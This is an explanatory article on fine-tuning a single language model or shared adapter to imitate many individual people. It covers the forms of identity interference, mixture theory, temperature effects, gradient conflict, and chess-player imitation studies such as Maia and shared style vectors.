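# Training One Language Model to Imitate Many Specific People: Do the Identities Interfere?

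## What it means to train one model on many people

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Training the model further on one person's letters, posts or chat messages makes its output resemble that person's writing. Developers now want to do this for many people at once, such as survey respondents, users of a service, characters in a novel, living people whose "digital twins" answer questions for them, and dead people imitated by "griefbots". A separate large model for each person would cost far too much, so the imitations usually share some or all of one model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

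Training one model to imitate many people may reduce its fidelity to each of them. Each target person, meaning a specific individual the model should imitate, has a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay constant across what that person says. When the same weights are used for several personas, one persona may affect how the model imitates another. Training on several people may also improve the imitation of each, since people who write in the same language about similar things have much in common. Identity interference is any loss of fidelity to one target person that comes from training the same model on other people.

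### From a message archive to a fine-tuned model

Suppose two friends, Mira and Tom, each hand over ten years of messages. Mira writes terse messages in lower case and doesn't eat meat. Tom writes long, cheerful paragraphs and talks constantly about his dog, Biscuit. Mira ends one message in ten with an exclamation mark, while Tom ends seven in ten with one.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small, specific set of texts. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) does this with private messages, splitting a person's history into separate conversations wherever more than six hours passed without a message. In each training example, the input is a conversation up to some point, and the target is the reply the person actually sent. For Mira, the input might be Tom's question about dinner on Friday and the target "cant, working". Training adjusts the weights to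 raise log P(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real reply y after the conversation x, summed over all the examples. The formula has no separate term for personality, so the model learns whatever makes Mira's replies easier to predict, whether that is her spelling or her opinion of steak.

Shi and colleagues' full archives averaged only 13,000 examples, or about 8.3 million tokens, and the computing cost less than five dollars. They then had people chat for three minutes with either an acquaintance or a model posing as that acquaintance. Their best fine-tuned model, a small open model with a store of the person's memories attached, passed as the real person in 44% of conversations. The best model that used only a prompt passed in 25%, about the same as a model fine-tuned on only 500 examples. Real people passed in 71%.

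Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind of adapter that most of this research uses. A layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer's output becomes Wx + BAx. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

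The adapter saves space because it holds r × (d + k) numbers, while W holds d × k. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the example values in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapter holds 65,536 numbers and W holds 16.8 million, 256 times as many. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes.

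Adapters also seem to degrade the model less than full fine-tuning does. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained a model on 72,652 messages from one volunteer's ten-year archive and chose LoRA because full fine-tuning made the model substantially worse. Shi and colleagues had the impression that LoRA produced fewer random changes of topic than full fine-tuning, but they didn't quantify the difference.

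### Five ways to serve Mira and Tom

Once the personal part of a model is a small detachable file, a developer can choose how much of it Mira and Tom share.

The simplest choice is pooled training without labels. Both archives go into one training set, and one adapter learns P(y | x) with nothing to mark whose reply y is. The model can infer the speaker only from the conversation, so at best it learns a mixture of the people who might be speaking. The conversation can narrow this down, since a question about Biscuit is probably for Tom.

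In pooled training with speaker labels, the model learns P(y | x, u), where u is a name, a token or a learned vector that identifies the speaker. The label can be a fixed string that training doesn't change, as in one method that *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a learned label made of ten "soft tokens", which are vectors placed before the prompt in place of words. Each user's vectors are a weighted combination of one shared set, so a new user adds only a short list of weights. All users still share the model's own adjustable weights.

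Giving each person a separate adapter removes that overlap. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes such a design, with a frozen base and adapters that share no parameters, so training on Tom cannot change Mira's adapter. The guarantee holds only while the developer loads one adapter at a time. *LILAC* (2026), a study of image generators, writes out the weights to show that if someone adds two adapters to the same base, both act on the same activations, and subjects that were separate in training can blend.

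A hybrid keeps a small private part for each user and shares the rest. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They extracted 32 common directions from adapters trained separately on one group of users, then measured how much of other users' adapters these directions captured. The 32 directions, under 1% of those available, captured between 54% and 68% of the "energy" (roughly the total size of the changes) in the other users' adapters. Random directions captured less than 1%. So their system trains a shared bank of 32 small adapter components, picks a few for each request based on the user's history and the question, and keeps only eight numbers specific to each user.

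The last option is to skip training and either describe Mira in the prompt or have software look up her old messages and paste in the relevant ones. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used this approach to imitate one of their co-authors from ten years of messages. Judges who knew the co-author preferred the imitation to a human friend's impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real person to the imitation in 13 of 20. Neither count differs reliably from chance.

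The costs fall in different places.

| Set-up | Storage for each extra person | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no labels | None; everyone uses one adapter | Little from any one person, but all archives must sit together |
| Pooled, speaker labels | A name, or a short list of weights | Some text from each person, marked as theirs |
| Separate adapters | 8.39 MB on a 7-billion-weight model (Sui and colleagues) | Enough from each person to train on alone |
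| Hybrid | 16 bytes, on top of about 151 MB that all share (Sui and colleagues) | A large pool of other people, then little from the new one |
| No training | The description itself, which adds 175 to 581 tokens to the prompt (Kirk and colleagues) | Whatever fits in the prompt |

Storage hardly matters for two friends. Sui and colleagues calculate that at 1,024 users, separate adapters need 8.6 gigabytes, while the hybrid still needs about 151 megabytes. The hybrid takes less storage from 17 users upward. Data is the harder constraint. On one of their classification tasks, a private adapter scored 79.3% with either one or 32 of the user's records, barely above the 78.3% of a model with no personal information. The user's full history raised the adapter's score only to 80.1%, while the hybrid reached 80.6% with a single record.

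The kind of data a person leaves also matters. In Guo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning captured the volunteer's everyday style, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best, though the volunteer's friends still picked out the real replies more often than any imitation.

Kirk and colleagues compared three of the set-ups by having 530 people rate the resulting assistants out of 100. Pooled training without labels scored 4.3 points above the untuned model, learned user vectors scored 5.8 points above it, and a personal prompt scored 3.6 points below it. So most of the benefit came from other people's data, and the user vectors added about 1.5 points. But participants rated only how much they liked each assistant, and people can like a model that doesn't sound like them, so these scores don't show how well each set-up imitates a person.

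### Four forms of interference

Suppose the developer has trained one adapter on both friends, with labels, and asks for Mira.

Blending occurs when the model's output falls between two people, with a rate or style that matches neither. For example, the model might end four in ten messages with an exclamation mark, whichever friend it is imitating. Leakage occurs when one person's trait appears in the imitation of another. For example, when asked about her Sunday, the imitation of Mira might say she took Biscuit to the beach, though Biscuit belongs to the other friend. The rest of the message may match Mira perfectly, so an average over many style features can miss leakage entirely.

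Forgetting depends on the order of training. The developer fits the adapter to Mira first and later continues with Tom's messages alone, after which Mira's label produces long, cheerful paragraphs like Tom's. Machine-learning researchers have known this problem as catastrophic forgetting since 1989, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which also gives the usual remedy of mixing some of the old data into the new. *EvoTale* (2026) shows this happening to identities in image models that learn characters one after another. With a single shared adapter, the first character grew less like itself as new ones were added, and sometimes came to resemble them. Forgetting one identity can thus be the same event as leakage from another.

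Destabilisation shows up when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. Asked twenty times whether Mira would move to the country, a model trained only on her answers no nineteen times. The joint model answers no twelve times and yes eight. Any one of those replies might sound like her, but the joint model's replies together no longer show a settled view.

Researchers have other names for much of this, though the meanings do not match exactly. In speech synthesis, *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (2022) uses "speaker leakage" for a model that ignores the requested speaker and produces a voice over-represented in similar training recordings. Work on image generators uses "identity confusion" and "style bleeding". "Character hallucination" matches least closely. *Character-LLM* (2023) uses it for knowledge that does not suit a character's identity or era, such as a medieval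 monk explaining computer code, and *CHARM* (2026) adds that the fact may be correct even though the character should not know it. Such knowledge generally comes from the base model's general training, so even a model trained on only one character can hallucinate in this sense.

A model can also mix people up without being trained on any of them. *AFA* (2026) had pairs of users with distinct personas share one jumbled conversation history. Replies leaned towards the right user only 36% of the time, against about 60% once the system kept track of who was speaking. This "persona confusion" looks exactly like leakage to the user, but it comes from a muddled prompt and can be reduced by keeping track of the speakers.

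### The single-person comparison

To tell whether training on Tom made the model worse at imitating Mira, one has to know how well it would have imitated her without him. A poor imitation of Mira is not enough evidence, because the model might have imitated her just as poorly if Tom had been left out.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, put this condition into a formula. Let T be data from the target, S data from elsewhere, A a training method and R the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

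R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when the same method does worse with the extra data than without it. Here T is Mira's archive, S is Tom's, and R is the error in predicting messages of Mira's that training never touched. The method has to be the same on both sides, since otherwise a difference in technique could pass for an effect of the data. Mira's own data has to be equal too: the same messages, and the same number of passes over them. If a joint run divides a fixed number of training steps between two friends, Mira gets half the practice, and she might have come out just as badly with Tom's half left empty. The base model has of course already absorbed text by countless other authors. Both runs start from it, so the comparison isolates what the additional target people do.

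Whether joint training helps or hurts can depend on the amount of data. The clearest demonstration comes from work on languages, where the harm is called "negative interference". Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, trained models on one language alone and on that language together with English, then tested them on finding names in text. Across six languages, the single-language models averaged 86.9 and the joint models 84.7. For French, the scores were 88.0 alone and 86.5 jointly. With only 100,000 sentences of French, however, the joint model did better, scoring 83.2 against 81.7, because the French-only model overfitted and adding English helped. *Interference Matrix* (2025) also found losses against single-language baselines, which were larger with some companion languages than with others. If people behave like languages in this respect,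 a study with fifty messages per person and one with five thousand could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

Few studies of people compare training on one person with training on many people pooled together. Guo and colleagues did only the first, and Kirk and colleagues did only the second. Sui and colleagues come closer. Their hybrid beat separate adapters on all twelve measures they report, which is some evidence that sharing can help. But their separate adapters were built on an adaptation that all users shared. They also scored only classifications, ratings and pieces of text, and no task required the model to keep up a persona through a conversation.

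An imitation can also slide towards the average because there is too little data about the person, even when the model is not shared. If Mira's messages never mention nuclear power, the best guess at her view is what people in general think. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who tested digital twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person. The twins' responses correlated only 0.20 with those of the people they stood for, and Peng and colleagues named the first fault "insufficient individuation". Yet each twin was prompted with one person's answers, without any training on other respondents. Had someone trained a single model on all the respondents and got the same result, interference would have seemed the likely cause. Training a separate model on each person distinguishes the two explanations. If Mira's imitation is still average, improving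 it requires more data from Mira, and removing Tom's data from the shared model will not help.

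## What theory predicts: mixture, average or majority

A model trained on several people can fail to match any one of them even when its training goes perfectly. Next-token training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. When several people wrote the data and nothing marks who wrote what, these are the group's frequencies. A researcher who finds a blend therefore has to know whether it is the correct solution to the training problem or a sign that training failed to reach that solution.

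### The mixture formula

Training minimises the average of −log p(u | c), where c is the conversation so far and u is the next utterance. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each u follows each c in the data. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write those frequencies as a mixture over everyone who might be speaking:

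p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here z is the speaker's hidden state, which covers their identity and their current beliefs, emotions and goals. The data don't include z. The term p(z | c) is the probability that the speaker is in state z, given the conversation so far, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u next. The integral adds up p(u | c, z) over all possible states, weighting each by p(z | c). With a finite list of people whose moods don't change, it becomes a weighted sum over those people.

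The formula is equivalent to picking a speaker at random, weighted by how likely each one is given the conversation, and letting that speaker write the reply. The model need not carry out these two steps, as long as it produces the same probabilities. The ideal model averages probabilities rather than people's traits, so if one person writes five-word messages and another writes fifty-word messages, it writes some of each length and hardly any near the average of about twenty-seven words.

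### Ana and Ben

Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of messages from two colleagues, Ana and Ben, whose office may move to another town. Ana writes "cheers" in 80% of her messages and backs the move 90% of the time. Ben writes "cheers" in 10% of his and backs the move 20% of the time. Assume that each person is equally likely to back the move whether or not the message includes "cheers".

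Without labels or any other clue to the speaker, the ideal model backs the plan with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. This is blending, because neither colleague backs the plan at close to that rate, even though Ana or Ben could have written each reply. Over twenty fresh conversations, the model would back the plan about eleven times and oppose it about nine times, which a researcher could equally well record as destabilisation.

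A clue in the conversation shifts the weights. If the message so far contains "cheers", Bayes' rule gives

P(Ana | "cheers") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89,

and support for the plan rises to 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.82. In a finished message without "cheers", Ana's chance is only 0.18 and support falls to 0.33. Two messages with "cheers" in the same conversation put Ana's chance at 0.98 and support at 0.89, almost her own rate.

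The model's own words also become part of the context. Once it has written "cheers", it is more likely to imitate Ana for the rest of that conversation. An ideal unlabelled model should therefore be more consistent within one conversation than across several. Similarly, Kang and colleagues don't count it as a model error when two runs from the same short list of a person's traits produce people who disagree, because the list fits many different people.

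If the model fully uses a speaker label, it puts all the weight on that person. It then backs the plan 90% of the time as Ana and 20% of the time as Ben, rather than blending the two. Without labels, more data or a larger model would not remove the blend, because 55% is the correct prediction.

### How close real models come

Kang and colleagues tested how well real models fit this theory. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Each model wrote eight possible next turns for the human speaker in each conversation. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with AI models (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), enquiries about restaurants and sights (MultiWOZ), and trip planning (DialOp). The pretrained models received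 only the transcript, while the instruction-tuned models also received an instruction to continue as the user.

One of the measures, MAUVE, scores how closely a set of model replies matches a set of human replies. A score of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among six pairs of models.

| Conversations | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
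|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The pretrained models are close to the human distribution in open conversation but much further from it in the two task-based collections. On MultiWOZ, two of the six instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher than their pretrained versions.

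A second test used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. If a model's probabilities are right, human replies and its own samples should have about the same perplexity. On Reddit, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 32.2 on human replies and 2.8 on its own, so its replies came from a very narrow range. The pretrained version scored 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own. Kang and colleagues describe the pretrained models as near parity, which overstates the match in some cases. The pretrained Mistral-24B scored 10.7 on human replies and 17.2 on its own on Reddit, and 3.6 and 9.0 on WildChat. These gaps suggest that it spreads its probability more widely than people's replies warrant.

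Diversity followed the same pattern. Eight replies to the same Reddit thread contained the equivalent of 6.2 to 6.5 distinct meanings when pretrained models wrote them, and 3.3 to 5.1 when instruction-tuned models did. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that instruction tuning makes the personality in z largely independent of the conversation. Whoever the context suggests, the model leans towards the default assistant, the character a chat model shows when nobody requests another. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on Ana and Ben therefore starts with a mixture that already includes the default assistant as a third speaker.

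These results support the mixture account more strongly for groups of people than for individuals. MAUVE compares the two sets of replies without matching them by conversation, so shuffling the replies among the speakers would not change the score. A model could score near 1 even if it gave Ben's answers when imitating Ana.

### From mixture to majority

The 55% figure holds only when the developer samples directly from the model's probabilities. Developers often lower the temperature, a setting τ that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. If the answer on the office move is a single word, the unlabelled model's 55% chance of backing the plan rises to 60% at τ = 0.5 and 88% at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, every answer backs the plan, even though Ana opposes it in one message out of ten and Ben in four out of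 five.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this kind of sharpening makes a model better than the people it learned from. In their set-up, k experts all face the same distribution of inputs x, and an expert drawn at random, with equal chances, answers each one. The learner has unlimited data and can fit any function. Under these conditions the trained model is exactly the average of the experts:

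f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If each answer has a score, such as the chance of winning after a chess move, the model's expected score is linear in the probabilities. At τ = 1 it is therefore the mean of the experts' scores and can't exceed the best expert's. But the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always choosing its most probable answer would beat every expert. This happens, for example, when each expert is right about a different part of the inputs and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test questions come from at least two of those parts.

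At low temperature, the model gives the answer with the highest average probability across the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but that answer need not be the one most people prefer. If two people each back a plan 40% of the time and a third always backs it, the average is 60%. The model then backs the plan, though two of the three usually oppose it.

The experiment used chess games from Lichess. Models with 50 million weights learned to predict the next characters in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They also had no labels identifying the players and no learned player vectors, so each model could only learn the combined play of everyone in its training data. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 100 games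 against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices are too similar for a vote to help much, and moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. The gains came mostly from a minority of positions. Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players blunder in different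 ways and that the vote cancels their blunders.

But those blunders help make a player recognisable. A model meant to imitate one particular player rated 1000 has to repeat that player's mistakes, so the improvement in play makes the imitation less faithful.

A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that most of the voters share. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on facts about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who each had only some of the facts right. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it was about as accurate as the experts. But these experts made their mistakes independently of one another, so the vote could remove most of them. When a model is trained on real people's writing, low temperature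 should preserve the habits that most of the group share and remove the rare ones. The vote is also taken separately on each question, so the majority answers to related questions can contradict one another.

With labels, a low temperature sharpens each person's probabilities rather than those of the mixture. At τ = 0.5, a perfectly labelled model backs the plan 99% of the time as Ana and 6% of the time as Ben, which exaggerates both people's leanings. A model trained on Ben alone would exaggerate his in the same way. A study that compares joint with single-person training must therefore sample both models at the same temperature, or the effect of sharpening may look like interference.

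### Opposed gradients

The theory so far assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit anything. Real training takes a limited number of small steps on a limited set of weights. Let g_A be the gradient of Ana's loss, the list of numbers that shows how fast her loss rises as each weight increases, and let g_B be the same for Ben. A training step on Ana's messages moves the weights θ a small distance η against her gradient. The effect on Ben's loss is approximately

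L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B).

A step that lowers Ana's loss also lowers Ben's if the inner product g_A · g_B is positive, and raises Ben's if it is negative. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a step for one person doesn't change the other's loss, to a first approximation) to −1 (opposite directions).

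A model with a single adjustable number shows how conflict arises. Let that number be the log-odds of backing the plan, and let q be the resulting probability. Ana's gradient is then q − 0.9 and Ben's is q − 0.2. At q = 0.1 both are negative, so training on either person's data raises q. At q = 0.5 they are −0.4 and +0.3, so they conflict. At q = 0.55 they are −0.35 and +0.35, so they cancel and training stops. An unlabelled model that has learned the correct mixture should therefore have directly opposed gradients. With labels and a separate number for each person, the two gradients act on different numbers and their inner product is zero. Conflict is therefore a warning sign mainly in a labelled model, which could in principle fit both people.

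Even there, conflict alone need not do harm. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, but argue that the conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. With sharp curvature, a step lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other's more, than a linear estimate from the gradients predicts. The formula above shows why size matters. If the developer steps along the sum of both gradients, Ben's loss changes by about −η(|g_B|² + g_A · g_B). At a cosine of −0.42, it still falls unless Ana's gradient is more than about 2.4 times as long as his.

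*Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the cosine between the gradients for computer code and medical text in one shared adapter. The medical gradient was about five times as long as the code gradient (2.13 against 0.43), so by this calculation a step along the sum of the two would make the model worse at code. When the two kinds of text had separate pathways, the gradients were almost at right angles.

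Such strong conflict doesn't seem typical. Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, found an average cosine of −0.054 between pairs of tasks, with a spread of 0.201, so many pairs hardly affected each other. But *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026), which measured gradients for 60 kinds of image editing in one adapter, found widespread, structured conflict, with one pair averaging about −0.30. None of these measurements compares people. Two colleagues writing in the same language about the same office probably have more in common than code and medicine do, but they may answer the same questions in opposite ways. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) also cautions that a cosine measured on an adapter's weights and one fixed batch of data is a diagnostic and doesn't prove what caused a loss.

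When two gradients conflict, Yu and colleagues' method removes from each the part that points against the other. But *Recon* (2023) found that methods of this type reduce the number of conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increase it. *Recon* instead finds the layers with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy of them. For Ana and Ben, that would mean sharing most of the weights and separating only the layers where their gradients conflict most.

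### Too little room in the adapter

An adapter of rank r can change a layer's output in only r independent directions. If Ana and Ben each need eight directions of their own, one adapter of rank 8 can't serve both fully. This limit matters less if people's needs overlap, and the overlap that Sui and colleagues found between users' adapters suggests that they overlap considerably. When an adapter has too few directions for everyone, keeping the changes that help many people lowers the total loss most, so rare personal traits should suffer first.

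Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, measured the effect of rank on three language tasks, using a model with 125 million weights. Three separate adapters, each of rank 8, averaged 89.9. Higher rank helped a single shared adapter, which scored 87.8 at rank 4, 88.4 at rank 8, 88.9 at rank 16 and 89.2 at rank 32. But the shared adapter at rank 32 still trailed the separate adapters, whose combined rank was 24, so lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the shared score at rank 32 to 89.9. The differences are a point or two on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and a persona may need more or less capacity than those tasks do.

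Training separate adapters and then averaging their weights does not avoid the problem. The mixture formula averages probabilities, and averaging weights does not guarantee the same result. Tian and colleagues report that accuracy with simple averaging on a set of vision tasks fell from 88.2% to 2.0% as the number of tasks rose from 5 to 15.

### Unequal data

If Ana supplies nine messages for every one of Ben's, the ideal unlabelled model backs the plan 83% of the time. Messages without "cheers" are much more typical of Ben, but after one of them the model still assigns a two-in-three probability to Ana being the speaker, so it backs the plan 67% of the time.

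The balance can also differ by subject. Abreu and colleagues weight each expert by the probability that they are the source of a given input, dropping the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer. In a second experiment, where simulated experts wrote mostly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each had only 1% of the facts right. This helps a model answer questions, but a model meant to imitate people may sound like Ana on budgets and Ben on football, a combination that matches no real person.

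Labels solve this in the ideal case, because Ben's rate is 20% no matter how few messages he wrote. In real training, Ana's messages still make up nine-tenths of the summed loss, so the gradient from her messages is likely to dominate. This is one of the conditions Yu and colleagues associate with harm.

### Labels the model doesn't use

A label lowers the loss only on words where it adds information. For the word that states a position on the office move, knowing the speaker cuts the ideal average loss from 0.69 to 0.41. Ana and Ben would use most other words equally often, and on those the label barely lowers the loss. The label is also redundant when a long conversation already reveals who is speaking. The trained model may therefore depend only weakly on the label. If its probabilities end up halfway between the ideal values with and without the label, its answers support the plan 72.5%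 of the time as Ana and 37.5% as Ben.

Models can learn to use labels. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half of the strings with their grammar. The loss was much lower when the labels were present at test time, but without them it was no better than that of a model trained with no labels.

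Training with labels also made the model worse at completing short unlabelled prompts. Given the first five symbols of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two were about equal, at 82% and 83%. Higuchi and colleagues attribute the gap on short prompts to the labelled model being worse at inferring the grammar from the text. A labelled model of Ana and Ben might likewise fail to draw the right conclusion from "cheers" if someone used it without a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which labels web pages with their addresses, deals with this problem by leaving the labels out of the last phase of training. Its tests with scrambled addresses indicate that the labels work mainly by grouping texts from the same source, so an arbitrary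 code for Ana should work about as well as her name.

### Telling the causes apart

Any of the last four problems could cause a labelled model to back the plan 37% of the time when imitating Ben, but their other effects would differ.

| Cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Rates between those of the two people, but single replies that fit one of them; more variation across conversations than within one | Add a label |
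| Low temperature | The most probable answer nearly every time; rare habits vanish | Sample at temperature 1 |
| Opposed gradients | Most harm to people who answer the same questions in opposite ways, especially the one with the smaller gradient | Give the conflicted layers separate weights |
| Limited rank | Fidelity falls as the developer adds people, and rare traits go first | Raise the rank |
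| Unequal data | Ben drifts towards Ana much more than Ana drifts towards Ben | Train on equal amounts from each |
| Ignored labels | Both drift towards the pooled average | Swap the labels and see whether the answers swap |

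## Chess players and synthetic voices

Chess is one of the few activities in which researchers can score an imitation exactly, because a model either predicts a player's move in a given position or doesn't. Regular online players also play thousands of games, enough to train a separate model for each player. These models provide the single-person baseline that most studies of writing lack. Researchers can score synthetic voices almost as exactly, because listeners and software can compare them with recordings of the real ones.

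### One model per player

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts with Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the moves people make. Each network learned from players of roughly one strength, so it predicts what a typical player at that level would do. The researchers chose 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games on Lichess. For each player, they copied one of the networks and continued training the copy on that player's games alone, adjusting all of its weights. They tested the personal models on other games by the same players, ignoring the first five moves by each side, which players tend to repeat. The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia network nearest the player's strength.

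This took a great deal of data, as results that include less active players show.

| Games by the player | Nearest skill-level model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When a personal model was trained on 1,000 of a player's games, it imitated that player less well than the model of the average player did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the personal model overfitted and suggest pooling data across players as a remedy.

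A gain of five percentage points adds up over many games. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and the player's own model predicts 55% of them while another player's model predicts 50%. The player's own model then gets about 150 more moves right. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is only about 39 moves. To identify who played a set of 100 games, the researchers ran all 400 models on the games and chose the most accurate one, which belonged to the right player 98% of the time.

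Much of that success comes from openings. Accuracy was 95% without each side's first five moves, and 55% with only the moves after each side's fifteenth. Using only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten points, gave 98.9%, slightly higher than using all moves. So the mistakes that a majority vote among players tends to remove are among the best clues to who is playing. The personal models predicted other people's moves less well than Maia did.

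### 47,864 players in one network

Training a separate copy of a network for every player on a large site would be impractical. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) instead trained one network to imitate 47,864 Lichess players. They first trained a base network of 15.7 million weights on more than 244 million of these players' games. The base network took only the board as input and correctly predicted 54.4% of moves.

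They then froze the base and added 24 adapter layers. Each layer contains 32 small adapters that all players share, and each player has a style vector that determines how much of each adapter to use. A softmax function turns the entries of the vector into positive weights αᵢ that sum to 1. The layer then builds that player's own adapter from the shared ones:

A = Σ αᵢAᵢ, B = Σ αᵢBᵢ, output = W₀x + ABᵀx

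Here W₀ is the frozen matrix of the base network, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two thin matrices of the i-th shared adapter. In practice each matrix is split into eight segments, each with its own 32 weights, so a style vector contains 8 × 32 = 256 numbers. All 24 layers use the same vector.

Training on one player's game updates the shared adapters and that player's style vector, but no other player's vector. Two players who make similar choices can end up with similar vectors and use almost the same weights, while dissimilar players can rely on different adapters. The separation is never complete because a softmax weight can be tiny but not zero, so every player's games affect the shared adapters at least slightly.

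With the style vectors, the network predicted 59.0% of moves on average, and between 45% and 69% for individual players. Part of the 4.6-point gain may reflect playing strength alone, since the base network received no information about each player's skill. McIlroy-Young's baseline was stricter because it accounted for skill level.

The comparison with separate models is more informative about interference. Across a wide range of game counts, the shared network came within one percentage point of models fine-tuned on one player each. It needed 12 to 13 seconds of computing per player, while a separate model took about 20 minutes. Training adjusted all the weights in the separate models but only the adapters in the shared network, so the gap of up to a point combines the effect of other players with the effect of training only adapters. Interference could be larger than the gap only if something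 else about the shared set-up improved the imitation and offset part of the loss.

Omi and colleagues also used the style vectors to identify players. Given 100 games by an unknown player, they froze the adapters, fitted a new vector to those games and looked for the stored vector that pointed in the most similar direction. This found the right player among 400 in 99.8% of cases. With 30 games it succeeded in 98.8%, compared with 94.0% for separate models. Among all 47,864 players it succeeded in 94.4%. Picking one person out of 47,864 is much harder than picking one out of 400, so the lower figure doesn't show that more players caused more interference. A direct test would be to train one network on the 400 and another on everyone, then compare how well each predicts the 400 players' moves.

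Identifying players also requires less than imitating them. Their vectors need only differ reliably from one another, and they could do so even if the network moved everyone's play somewhat towards the average. The prediction scores are better evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale.

The method also worked in Rocket League, a kind of football played with cars, where the model predicts steering, acceleration, jumps and other controls at once. Style vectors for 2,000 players raised the share of fully correct predictions from 53.1% to 56.1%, and the system picked the right player out of the 2,000 in 86.7% of cases.

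### Two players under one label

Omi and colleagues also tested what happens when the network can't distinguish two people. They merged two players' games as if one person had played them all, trained a single style vector on the result, and compared it with the average of the players' own vectors. Over a large number of pairs, in both chess and Rocket League, the two vectors were highly similar, while similarity across the population was generally low. Training on the pooled games had thus produced a blend of the two players.

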